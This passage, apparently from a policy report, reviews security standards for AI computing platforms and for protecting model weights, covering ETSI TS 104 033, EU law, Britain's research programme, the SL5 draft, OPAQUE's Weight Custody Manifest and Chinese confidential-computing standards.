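- The government already includes baseline security requirements in its purchasing, partly through "Modular Security Schedules" in contracts. The department did not name EN 304 223 as one of these requirements.
- The government is considering how to support assurance for specific products, with checks that reflect how critical the supplier is.

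The department also mentioned independent assessments of the government's most critical systems and a red-teaming programme, both of which test systems the government already runs.

The answer therefore does not commit Britain to a new purchasing rule. A company can sell AI to the government without following EN 304 223 unless the contract requires it. The Pentagon's 2007 order on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) was much firmer, since it set a minimum version and required buyers to justify exceptions in writing. Britain could similarly require EN 304 223 in its contracts. This would probably improve suppliers' documentation and testing, but would create little demand for secure chips.

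### What an AI platform must have under TS 104 033

Hardware does appear in ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, which covers AI servers in data centres and smaller installations closer to users. It builds on *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a report by an ETSI industry group. China's GB/T 45958 also sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms.

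Clause 5.1 covers the security of the platform. Its strictest hardware requirement is that external physical interfaces, such as debugging ports, be disabled after manufacture. The platform must also block remote access by accounts with full administrator privileges and protect data that it sends or receives. The clause recommends, but does not require, checking that a model is intact before running it, detecting intrusions, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

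The same clause requires secure boot. The specification does not define the term, but it normally means that a machine checks each piece of start-up software and refuses to run anything unapproved. ETSI includes the TPM and remote attestation in an example of how to comply, but a platform could also comply by checking its own software without sending evidence to a customer. A developer that wanted proof before releasing the key to its model would then have nothing to verify.

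Clause 5.2 covers services for the platform's customers, and more of it bears on confidential computing:

- **Storage and transmission (5.2.2):** The platform shall keep models and datasets confidential. It "should" support hardware-bound decryption, which allows only a machine with a designated accelerator to decrypt a model. ETSI considers this very useful for models that run on equipment outside a data centre, where copying is a particular worry.
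- **Processing (5.2.3):** The platform shall provide "secure and isolated environments". It "should" protect the connection between the CPU and the accelerator through encryption, isolation or both.
- **Sharing an accelerator (5.2.4):** The platform shall prevent one tenant from using or reaching another's share of the accelerator. It "should" do this in hardware.
- **Training (5.2.5):** A platform that trains models shall be able to resume a run after a fault or an attack.
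- **Attack detection, logs and records (5.2.6 to 5.2.8):** The platform shall offer protected storage for AI logs. It "should" detect attacks made through a model's inputs and outputs, and "should" keep verifiable records of how developers built a model.

The processing rule is the most important one for model weights, but ETSI does not specify how the isolation must work or whom it must keep out. The note to the rule is about breaches between tenants, which ordinary virtual machines already help to prevent. A cloud company could therefore argue that these machines comply, even though its own administrators could read the weights in memory. The clause on sharing accelerators supports this reading, because it restricts access to the isolation service to a group that includes administrators.

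That clause also puts several of its "shall" rules under the heading "example". This is probably a formatting mistake, but a supplier could use it to dispute whether those rules are binding.

| Feature | Status in TS 104 033 | What a conforming product could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Required | Attestation to a remote customer |
| Isolated processing | Required | A TEE, and arguably any protection from the operator |
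| Separation of tenants on an accelerator | Required | Separation in hardware |
| Hardware-bound decryption | Recommended | The whole feature |
| Protected link between CPU and accelerator | Recommended | The whole feature |
| Enclaves and unique hardware keys in the CPU and accelerator | Informative annex | All of them |

### The part that ETSI moved to an annex

The annexes to TS 104 033 describe a much stronger design. Annex B lists a root of trust, a unique hardware key and an enclave for the host, and the same three for the accelerator. ETSI's term for the enclave is a "hardware-mediated execution environment", which is close to what this reference calls a TEE. Annex C explains how to combine the two enclaves:

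1. An administrator requests a confidential environment.
2. The host's enclave measures its own side and sets up the environment there.
3. It asks the accelerator's enclave to do the same and return its measurements.
4. The host's enclave checks those measurements, using attestation if necessary.
5. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two enclaves agree on a key for the link between them.

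According to Annex D, even the administrators of the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot get into the finished environment. This is close to the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, but all three annexes are informative, so a manufacturer can ignore them and still claim conformity.

According to the document's change history, ETSI's committee moved the components from the main text to Annex B in January 2026. In March, two months before publication, it changed "shall" to "should" throughout the annex. The second change probably followed from the first, because informative text cannot impose requirements.

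ETSI gives no reason for the move. One plausible reason is that some of the material was hard to test, since a note in Annex B describes the connections between components as "not directly visible and not testable". The move benefited suppliers whose accelerators lack an enclave, because their products can still conform.

Even if the annexes had been mandatory, two manufacturers could have followed them and still been unable to connect their enclaves. The specification does not refer to SPDM or TDISP, the protocols that connect accelerators to protected memory, or to the IETF's attestation documents.

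### How the press described it

ETSI (2026) announced that TS 104 033 "defines the mandatory security requirements" for AI platforms, but described the components as recommended. News reports were less careful. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists hardware-bound decryption and confidential computing among the platform's protections without mentioning that both are optional. Conversely, it says shared accelerators "should" isolate users, although the specification requires this. CADE's *ETSI publishes security standard for AI computing platforms* refers to "security requirements" in general.

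These mistakes could be expensive for a buyer. A company that asked for "compliance with TS 104 033" after reading such a report might expect confidential computing and receive a server whose operator can read the company's model. To avoid this, the company would have to list the optional features in the contract and say how the supplier must prove they work.

### How a standard gets legal force in the EU

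Following a harmonised standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal brings a presumption of compliance only with the legal duties that the standard addresses. In October 2026 the Commission cited the AI Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following it brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider still has to demonstrate its cybersecurity in some other way.

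The corresponding cybersecurity standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282, supports the Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems resist attack. It deals with threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. It also covers confidentiality attacks, but describes them as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, which would not include a technician copying weights from a server's memory.

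The draft places ordinary cybersecurity for the underlying computers "outside the scope of this document". This is sensible, because other standards already cover servers. It also means the AI Act's own cybersecurity standard is unlikely to require confidential computing.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the more promising route for hardware. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from 11 December 2027. *CEN-CLC JTC 13 / WG 9* (Kokx, 2025) lists 41 items that the Commission requested to support the Act, including standards for processors and hypervisors. The first standard, on general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

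| Subject | Standard | Law | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management for high-risk AI | EN 18286 | AI Act | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | prEN 18282 | AI Act | Draft, consultation due to close on 15 July |
| Hypervisors and containers | EN 304 635 | Cyber Resilience Act | Draft, before the formal vote on 11 November |
| Processors with security functions | EN 50765 | Cyber Resilience Act | Draft, consultation closed |

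The hypervisor standard is one of 17 that ETSI is writing. cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026) reports that no standard for this law had been cited by 11 November, so none yet gave a presumption of conformity. Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA requirements standards mapping* lists a draft for secure processors, separate from ETSI's set, from a committee at CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards.

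Under Article 32 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer of processors with security functions can assess its own product if it fully applies a cited harmonised standard. Otherwise it generally has to pay for an outside assessment. If the draft standard is cited, manufacturers whose chips already match it would be best placed to avoid that cost. Hypervisors and tamper-resistant processors are in a stricter class and need outside assessment or certification in any case.

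Even so, the Cyber Resilience Act may do little for confidential computing. The law is mainly meant to protect a product's users from attackers, whereas confidential computing protects a tenant from the machine's owner. A server that lets its owner read the memory is working normally by most security standards. The law is also limited to products and the cloud services that support their functions, so a cloud company that writes a hypervisor for its own servers and never sells it may fall outside the hypervisor standard.

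### Why ETSI's documents do not give a presumption

ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, said when it announced TS 104 033 that the specification would support compliance with the AI Act. A company could reasonably use it as evidence of good practice, but would still have to persuade the authorities that it was sufficient, because the Commission has not cited the specification. In its disclaimer, ETSI offers no warranty that the document "conforms to any law".

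EN 304 223 has the higher status of a European Standard, but the Commission has not cited it either. Its foreword mentions no request from the Commission, whereas the foreword to prEN 18282 records one to CEN and CENELEC. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link EN 304 223 to any EU directive or regulation. That entry is weak evidence on its own, because the catalogue also lists none for the hypervisor draft, which ETSI wrote for an EU law.

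A document written specifically for the AI Act does not necessarily give a presumption of conformity either. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a CEN-CENELEC guide to the Act's harmonised standards that will not give one because it contains no requirements.

The formal process gives outsiders a chance to object, but CEN and CENELEC have shortened it for AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive result in the public consultation can skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but a company that finds a costly mistake in a draft could have to wait until the revision for a fix. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to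 make the way these bodies write AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Britain has no vote on EU law, but its national standards body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC. British companies can therefore help shape standards they will need for exports to the EU.

### What the AI Act's postponement changes

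The EU has delayed most of the duties for high-risk AI. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay, but they chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the cybersecurity standard is still unfinished.

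The delay reduces the immediate pressure on providers to buy security products. It may also leave gaps afterwards, because the rules generally apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch early and avoid the new duties for some time. The delay probably has little effect on secure chips, since the planned cybersecurity standard doesn't cover the computers on which AI runs.

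Article 55 of the AI Act, which the postponement does not affect, is more relevant to valuable model weights. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A TEE could help a developer meet this duty, but so could guarded buildings and strict access controls, and the article does not require any specific measure.

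### Britain's research programme

Britain is also studying the hardware problems that its code left out. On 29 January 2026 it published a call for information on behalf of a joint research programme. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. They want better ways to protect model weights and other sensitive data without slowing AI systems down.

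The programme lists eight possible research areas. Several concern the hardware directly:

- secure boot and attestation that cover the whole system, from the chip to the model's weights
- controls that stop people from copying weights and confirm that a machine is running the approved ones
- confidential computing that is easier to verify and better at resisting side-channel attacks
- monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, to catch intruders moving between machines or taking data out

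Another area is cross-domain technology, which controls the flow of information between networks with different levels of trust. Britain regards this as a national strength and wants to adapt it to AI. The main processors and GPUs with confidential computing come from American companies, so British suppliers may find it easier to test those chips, or to sell systems that surround them, than to make competing ones.

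The government says it wants Britain to be "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment" and that the programme supports national security and growth. Better security could help attract developers that worry about theft, although the supply of electricity and chips probably matters more to companies choosing where to build a data centre.

The government asked respondents who would buy stronger protection, how much risk those customers would accept and how much investment the threat justified. It also asked what would speed up adoption, giving standards as one example. In its reply, the Confidential Computing Consortium called for compatible attestation reports.

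The government said it would use replies to the call to set research priorities and plan technical pilots, including structured evaluations in a controlled environment. Those evaluations could give buyers independent evidence of how well a particular hardware protection works, which neither EN 304 223 nor TS 104 033 provides. The call was not a procurement or a funding competition, so suppliers had no promise of sales.

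## The SL5 draft standard and the Weight Custody Manifest: rules for protecting model weights

ETSI's AI security standard requires "proportionate protections" for confidential model weights and leaves developers to decide what those are. Two texts from 2026 are far more specific. In March the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI developers that want to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. In September OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification for unlocking a model only on hardware the model's owner has approved. No regulator required either text, and it was unclear who would follow them.

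### Five levels of attacker

SL5 means Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND set out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
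| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The top security levels are much harder to reach than SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 likely methods of attack and estimates that a developer could introduce them in 6 to 12 months. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

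They mainly have in mind a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Such a model may be worth more for its work inside the company than for what customers would pay to use it, so the company could afford to keep it off the internet. The draft therefore puts the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the computers that handle the weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave:

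time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound data rate

If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them at one megabit per second would take about 93 days, and at a tenth of that rate about two and a half years. The draft sets no figure. The method works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, but it slows down even an intruder whom nobody has noticed.

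The limit does little to protect encryption keys, because a 256-bit key would get through the slower connection in about three milliseconds. An attacker who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it elsewhere, so the draft also requires accelerators to keep their keys where the rest of the server cannot read them.

### Who wrote the draft and why it builds on NIST's catalogue

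The task force began work in March 2025. It describes a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators, and a separate group of executives. The contributors it names include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the draft, being listed does not imply agreement with everything in it. Chip providers took part in the executive group, but the list, which was still incomplete, identifies nobody as working for NVIDIA, AMD or Intel.

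The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. Control SC-49, for instance, requires hardware to separate "organization-defined security domains". The draft defines these domains as the accelerator's secure environment and the host, meaning the rest of the server and its software.

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for using this format. High-security organisations already know the catalogue, those that follow it can add the new requirements more easily, and readers can see exactly what SL5 changes. RAND adapted its SL3 controls from the same catalogue, which should help a developer that wants to move to a higher security level.

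Version 0.1 deliberately covers only the work a developer must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. Later versions will build on the US Department of Defense's Impact Level 6 requirements. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

### What an accelerator would have to do

The draft requires an accelerator to protect the model even if an attacker controls the host. The weights arrive encrypted. Before decrypting them, the accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it will use, and even an administrator with full privileges cannot override the block. The accelerator encrypts any output before restoring the host's access.

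The table compares the draft's five main hardware requirements with what chips offered in 2026. The draft identifies the gaps in memory isolation, tamper protection and code checking. The other entries rely on the manufacturers' product descriptions.

| Requirement | What current chips provide |
|---|---|
| A built-in root of trust, with an identity set at the factory, protected keys and attestation | NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have a root of trust and support attestation |
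| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, isolation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | NVIDIA encrypts its links for groups of up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent |
| Execution of signed code only | Blackwell's code verification depends on the CPU's TEE |

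Current designs therefore come closest to the requirements on identity and attestation and fall furthest short on physical attacks. Relying on the CPU is a weakness, because the TEE.fail attack on CPUs also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. An accelerator that controlled its own isolation would not depend on the CPU for it, but it would still have to resist physical probing.

Signed code can also leak a model if an attacker combines approved operations in the wrong order. Suppose one signed, non-malicious program copies data between areas of memory and another sends finished answers to the host. A compromised host might use the first to put weights where the second expects an answer, so that the second sends it the weights.

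Thiergart and colleagues found no protection against this in current products and suggest two solutions. One is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. The other is for the developer to merge the operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second solution would not require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the developer's software.

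Under the firmware rule, accelerators must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but a spy who stole the manufacturer's signing key could still install malicious firmware. Caliptra lets the buyer add its own signature, but the SL5 draft does not require this. The draft does require buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

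### Asking for features before the chip exists

Chip makers cannot add most of these features to a finished accelerator, so the features have to be in the design before tapeout, when it is sent for manufacturing. The draft therefore tells developers to put the features in their purchase contracts and to approach chip makers before the architecture is fixed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively".

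Earlier hardware standards support this argument. At the three-to-four-year pace of TDISP and Caliptra, features first requested in March 2026 would arrive between early 2029 and early 2030. The 2028 target therefore looks unrealistic unless chip makers were already working on similar features, and even 2029 would be tight. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

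AI developers also have less influence over chip makers than Google and Microsoft had with Caliptra. A developer that rents its accelerators has to persuade the cloud company to pass its demands on to the chip maker. The chip maker then has to decide whether a few very cautious customers justify adding features that most buyers will not use.

Requesting the wrong feature could also be expensive. The safest requests are for extensions of protections that chip makers already sell, such as encrypting links among more accelerators. Tamper protection for all the computing cores is riskier to request, because the draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. A chip maker could not start designing from that requirement alone.

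### Unlocking a model on the customer's hardware

An SL5 network has no publicly reachable systems, so it is of little use for a model that a company wants to sell to outsiders. The Weight Custody Manifest addresses that problem. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it "protects the model from the customer." *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds kept within their own country. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, a contract can forbid copying but cannot prevent it.

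The process resembles the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed for rented servers. The model's owner approves the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. A key broker then checks attestation evidence from the CPU, and from the GPU if the conditions require it. It also checks that no one has revoked the certificates behind that evidence. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key.

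The owner, or someone the owner trusts, has to control the broker, because a customer who controlled it could skip the checks. The owner can withdraw access if the conditions change. Refusing a key prevents the next launch, but a program that already has the key could keep running unless its software requires it to request the key again.

### What the 91 tests prove

OPAQUE published the specification as a developer preview, with a Python software kit and 91 conformance tests. The four levels of the test suite have 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, in that order. The tests use synthetic evidence instead of evidence from a real chip, and the suite creates its own substitute for a manufacturer's root certificate. They also skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

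A program that passes all 91 tests therefore follows the protocol's logic on made-up inputs. It might still misread a real attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU or accept a forged one, because the tests largely leave out the difficult part, which is validating real reports. A supplier could truthfully advertise a perfect score without ever running the software on a protected chip. The public demonstration has the same limitation, since it runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key.

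OPAQUE's own trials provide better evidence. Pogorelec reports that the company ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of the software kit also matched across 5,948 files, which helps a customer confirm that the software matches its source code. A developer would still have to test the exact machine it planned to use.

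Physical attacks are a more serious problem for the manifest than for an ordinary cloud service because the attacker may be the customer, who owns the building and can open the server at leisure. The broker cannot tell when an attacker has extracted a chip's attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges this problem and does not claim to have solved it. The manifest should stop casual copying and breaches of contract by people with only software access, but it is much weaker against a customer willing to tamper with the hardware.

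### What could give the texts force

**Developers' own policies.** An AI company could promise to meet SL5 before it trains or runs a model above a certain capability level. The draft lets each company choose that level, so a company could endorse the standard and still decide that none of its models need to meet it yet. The draft also lets the company's security chief approve its facilities. The task force asks whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and an outsider would have good reason to doubt that it does.

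**Contracts** are the most natural route for the manifest, because the owner of a sought-after model can withhold the key from any customer that refuses its terms. But a company that wants a model on its own servers can instead download an open one without accepting a key broker. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, released its V4 models openly in April 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The manifest is therefore likely to appeal only to owners whose models are clearly better than the free ones.

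An insurer could make either text a condition of cover. SL5 is a poor fit because the insurer would have to price the risk of a billion-dollar attack by a foreign state and hire its own inspectors. RAND's SL3 looks more practical because it is a fixed list of controls aimed at criminals and insiders. No insurer is publicly known to have adopted either.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to certain models under a voluntary framework, a request that does not require them to guard the weights. NIST reviews SP 800-53 overlays submitted by other organisations and publishes those it accepts on its website. A listing would make the SL5 draft easier to find and more respectable, but would not oblige anyone to follow it.

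In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for treating AI developers as strategic national assets because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. Supporters of lighter regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly, and a company does have reason to protect a model worth billions. But it would bear only part of the harm if a hostile state stole and used the model, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

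Reaching full SL5 may require government help. The NSA certifies network encryptors that are stronger than the FIPS 140-3 level 3 devices in the draft, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. Private companies also cannot vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency.

### Adoption by late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is accurate, two companies whose security leaders contributed to the SL5 draft were still about two levels below SL5.

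Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention SL5 in their published replies. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed more investment to counter advanced state-backed threats and called for cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies were also recruiting from US intelligence. Hiring experienced people is quicker than redesigning a chip. It shows that the companies take the threat seriously, but not that they have adopted the standard.

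There is even less evidence for the manifest. It was three months old, and OPAQUE itself ran the only hardware trials that Pogorelec describes. She names no model developer that uses the manifest.

### Cost, feasibility and who chose the authors

SL5 would make AI research slower and more awkward. Two authorised people have to be present in the secure areas at all times, and engineers cannot write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that cuts radio emissions to a ten-billionth of their power, although the task force is unsure whether such strong shielding is necessary.

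The rules may hinder training most. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any large transfer between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make training across several sites infeasible. A company that accepted these limits while its competitors did not might lose its lead.

The task force applies the strictest rules only to systems that handle the weights. Experiments can run elsewhere on the secure network under looser rules, and a company can prepare the buildings and chips now and accept the daily restrictions later. This eases the burden, but the preparations are expensive even if the company never uses them.

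Some requirements may not be achievable. The draft calls for screening all outside data for material designed to corrupt an AI model, but notes that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. It also leaves open whether any long-distance network link can withstand a determined state attacker. Publishing early is easier to defend for chips and buildings, where waiting would use up the time needed to build them, than for problems that nobody knows how to solve. For data screening, the requirement amounts to using the best available methods and funding research.

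The choice of authors is also open to criticism, because the task force selected its own members and the same few people recur across this field. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of the security company Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report that defined the levels. Two of his colleagues contributed to the SL5 draft. All three also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, whose experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, sells security assessments to AI companies, and *AI Security Priorities* discloses that more AI security standards could expand the company's market.

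The recommendations may still be right despite that interest. Few people understand both AI systems and state espionage, and most of them work for companies or agencies with something at stake. RAND also told the agenda's peer reviewers about the conflicts and asked them to look for bias. The SL5 draft is free to read, states its doubts and invites criticism. But outsiders have no vote on it, and a chip maker that thinks a requirement is unworkable can only try to persuade the task force or ignore the result.

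OPAQUE's position is simpler, because it sells the kind of product that the Weight Custody Manifest would make more useful. In August 2026 OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a format for recording what an AI system ran and which rules applied. It developed TRACE with AMD, Intel and others, and shared control of it by contributing it to the Linux Foundation, hoping to establish a common format before customers were committed to incompatible ones. Contributing the manifest in the same way would give model owners and chip makers a better chance to change it before they had to depend on it.

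## China's standards for confidential computing and AI chips

In 2025 China issued a national standard for confidential computing and another for the platforms that run AI, and a Chinese association issued a specification for AI chips in data centres. All three are voluntary, and the chip specification only recommends a trusted execution environment (TEE). But a voluntary standard can be harder to avoid in China than the SL5 draft is in the United States, because state buyers, certifiers and regulators can all rely on it.

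### How a recommended standard can bind

The prefix of a Chinese standard shows its formal rank:

| Rank | Prefix | Formal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | Suppliers must comply |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T (the T is for *tuijian*, "recommended") | Voluntary |
| Industry standard, from a ministry or agency | Varies, for example GM/T for cryptography | Voluntary |
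| Association standard | T/, then the association's initials | Voluntary |

State purchasing can make a recommended standard binding in practice. GB/T 22239-2019, which sets the basic requirements for the multi-level protection scheme, is only a recommended standard, but state agencies and banks had already written the scheme into their tenders.

Certification can have a similar effect, because a voluntary specification may require a certificate that only a state body issues. The chip specification requires one for cryptography. Standards also cite each other, so a buyer who asks for one standard may also get the requirements of those it cites.

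Regulators can use a recommended standard to decide whether a company has met a vague legal duty. SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions* reports that China's cybersecurity committee develops standards to support the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Enforcement is still not guaranteed. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates another recommended standard, on the safety of generative AI services, and its introduction says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

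### TC260 and the people who draft for it

That committee, the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260), works under the Standardization Administration of China and is responsible for both national standards discussed here. In August 2025 it announced seven new standards, asked for public comments on two plans for future ones, and invited organisations to help revise four more.

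The drafting lists show who drafted the standards, although drafters need not be members of the committee. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), the AI platform standard, lists more than 50 organisations, with Huawei first. The others include China's three main telecommunications operators, AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek, security companies, universities, and two research institutes of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

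The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) helped draft all three texts. It is subordinate to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to the translators' note to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). The state therefore helps draft the texts as well as approving them.

### GB/T 45230: a framework for confidential computing

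The Standardization Administration of China's *Data security technology* (2025), or GB/T 45230, took effect on 1 August 2025. Its definition of confidential computing depends on trusted hardware, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's does, but its introduction also describes hiding a program's code. The standard describes an attack by other software on the same machine, not by someone physically probing the hardware.

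The framework in GB/T 45230 has four layers (hardware, system software, system services and applications), with security management across all of them. An annex gives examples such as banks pooling financial data and hospitals sharing medical records. The standard is intended as a reference for designing or assessing products. Its normative references cover terminology and a test for random numbers but no particular cipher, so they do not require manufacturers to use Chinese encryption.

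A framework like this is hard to test a product against, but an association standard soon filled the gap. On 17 October 2025 the Global Computing Consortium, an industry alliance, published *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (2025), which requires platforms to follow the structure of GB/T 45230. CESI and Huawei head its list of drafters. A conforming platform must:

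- keep ordinary software out of the protected environment's memory and other hardware
- hold a root key that nobody can replace, or read without permission
- check each stage of start-up and stop if a signature is wrong
- sign attestation reports with a hardware root of trust and answer a fresh challenge
- protect the connection between the processor and other devices, through access control or encryption

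Attestation of the accelerator is recommended but not required, so a customer could verify the processor and still have no evidence about the accelerator, which holds most of the model.

Testers give the platform a score out of 126. Chinese and international algorithms count equally, so a platform scores higher if it supports both the Chinese cipher SM4 and AES. An accelerator gets three points if it runs a model no more than 15% slower in confidential mode, and still gets half a point if it runs more than 60% slower. NVIDIA's published slowdowns are all below 8%, which would earn the full three points.

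The scoring is more lenient on memory. Under the text, a platform "shall" encrypt the protected environment's memory, but the scoring table lets manufacturers choose either hardware isolation or memory encryption and counts the other as an extra. A platform could apparently earn its basic points with isolation alone, leaving data readable to anyone who taps the wires to the memory chips. Because the Global Computing Consortium sets no pass mark, a buyer would need the detailed scores to find out whether a platform encrypts its memory.

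### GB/T 45958 and its European counterpart

GB/T 45958, the AI platform standard, took effect on 1 February 2026. It covers largely the same topics as ETSI's TS 104 033, published three months later. Both apply mainly to data centres and smaller installations closer to users, and both divide the platform into three layers.

| | GB/T 45958 | TS 104 033 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Resources, scheduling, application support | Hardware, basic software, application enabling |
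| Main structure | Security functions by layer, then management, then each party's responsibilities | Requirements for the platform, then services for its customers |
| Intended users | Those who design, build, use and maintain platforms | Platform designers |
| Related standards | Chinese standards on multi-level protection, cloud services, personal information and data processing | European standards on consumer devices and AI security |

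The Chinese standard and TS 104 033 differ most in who has duties. The Chinese standard assigns duties to the platform provider and to the providers of data, models and applications, and it includes a clause on personal information. TS 104 033 concentrates on the platform and covers AI-specific services in more detail. One of these services is a "bill of materials" for a model, which is a protected record of its training data, the earlier models it builds on and its test results.

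GB/T 45958 defines AI servers and accelerators and sets out security functions for the resource layer. It also has a management clause on *mima*, a word that can mean passwords or cryptography and probably means cryptography here. None of its four normative references is a standard for chips, TEEs or ciphers. As with TS 104 033, a buyer would have to ask for memory encryption or attestation separately.

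TS 104 033 and the Chinese standard look related. TS 104 033 builds on ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a February report with almost the same title as the Chinese standard. TC260 published a draft of its standard on 15 May 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the draft covered security modules and service interfaces, which are also prominent in the ETSI report. Neither appears in the headings of the final Chinese standard.

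One text may have influenced the other, and the dates make it more likely that the ETSI report influenced the Chinese draft than the reverse. The documents do not establish shared authorship. The Chinese standard names its drafters, but ETSI credits the report to an industry group and the specification to a technical committee, without naming companies.

### What the chip specification requires

The third text, the Cybersecurity Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), or T/CSAC 024, covers the accelerator itself. It was published on 28 November 2025 and took effect on 28 May 2026. Only its "shall" items count towards conformity, but it also includes tests for its recommendations, which manufacturers can take voluntarily.

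| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique identifier | A certificate based on a hardware root of trust |
| Interfaces | A way to close debugging ports, authentication for their use, and no interface that bypasses the chip's protections | – |
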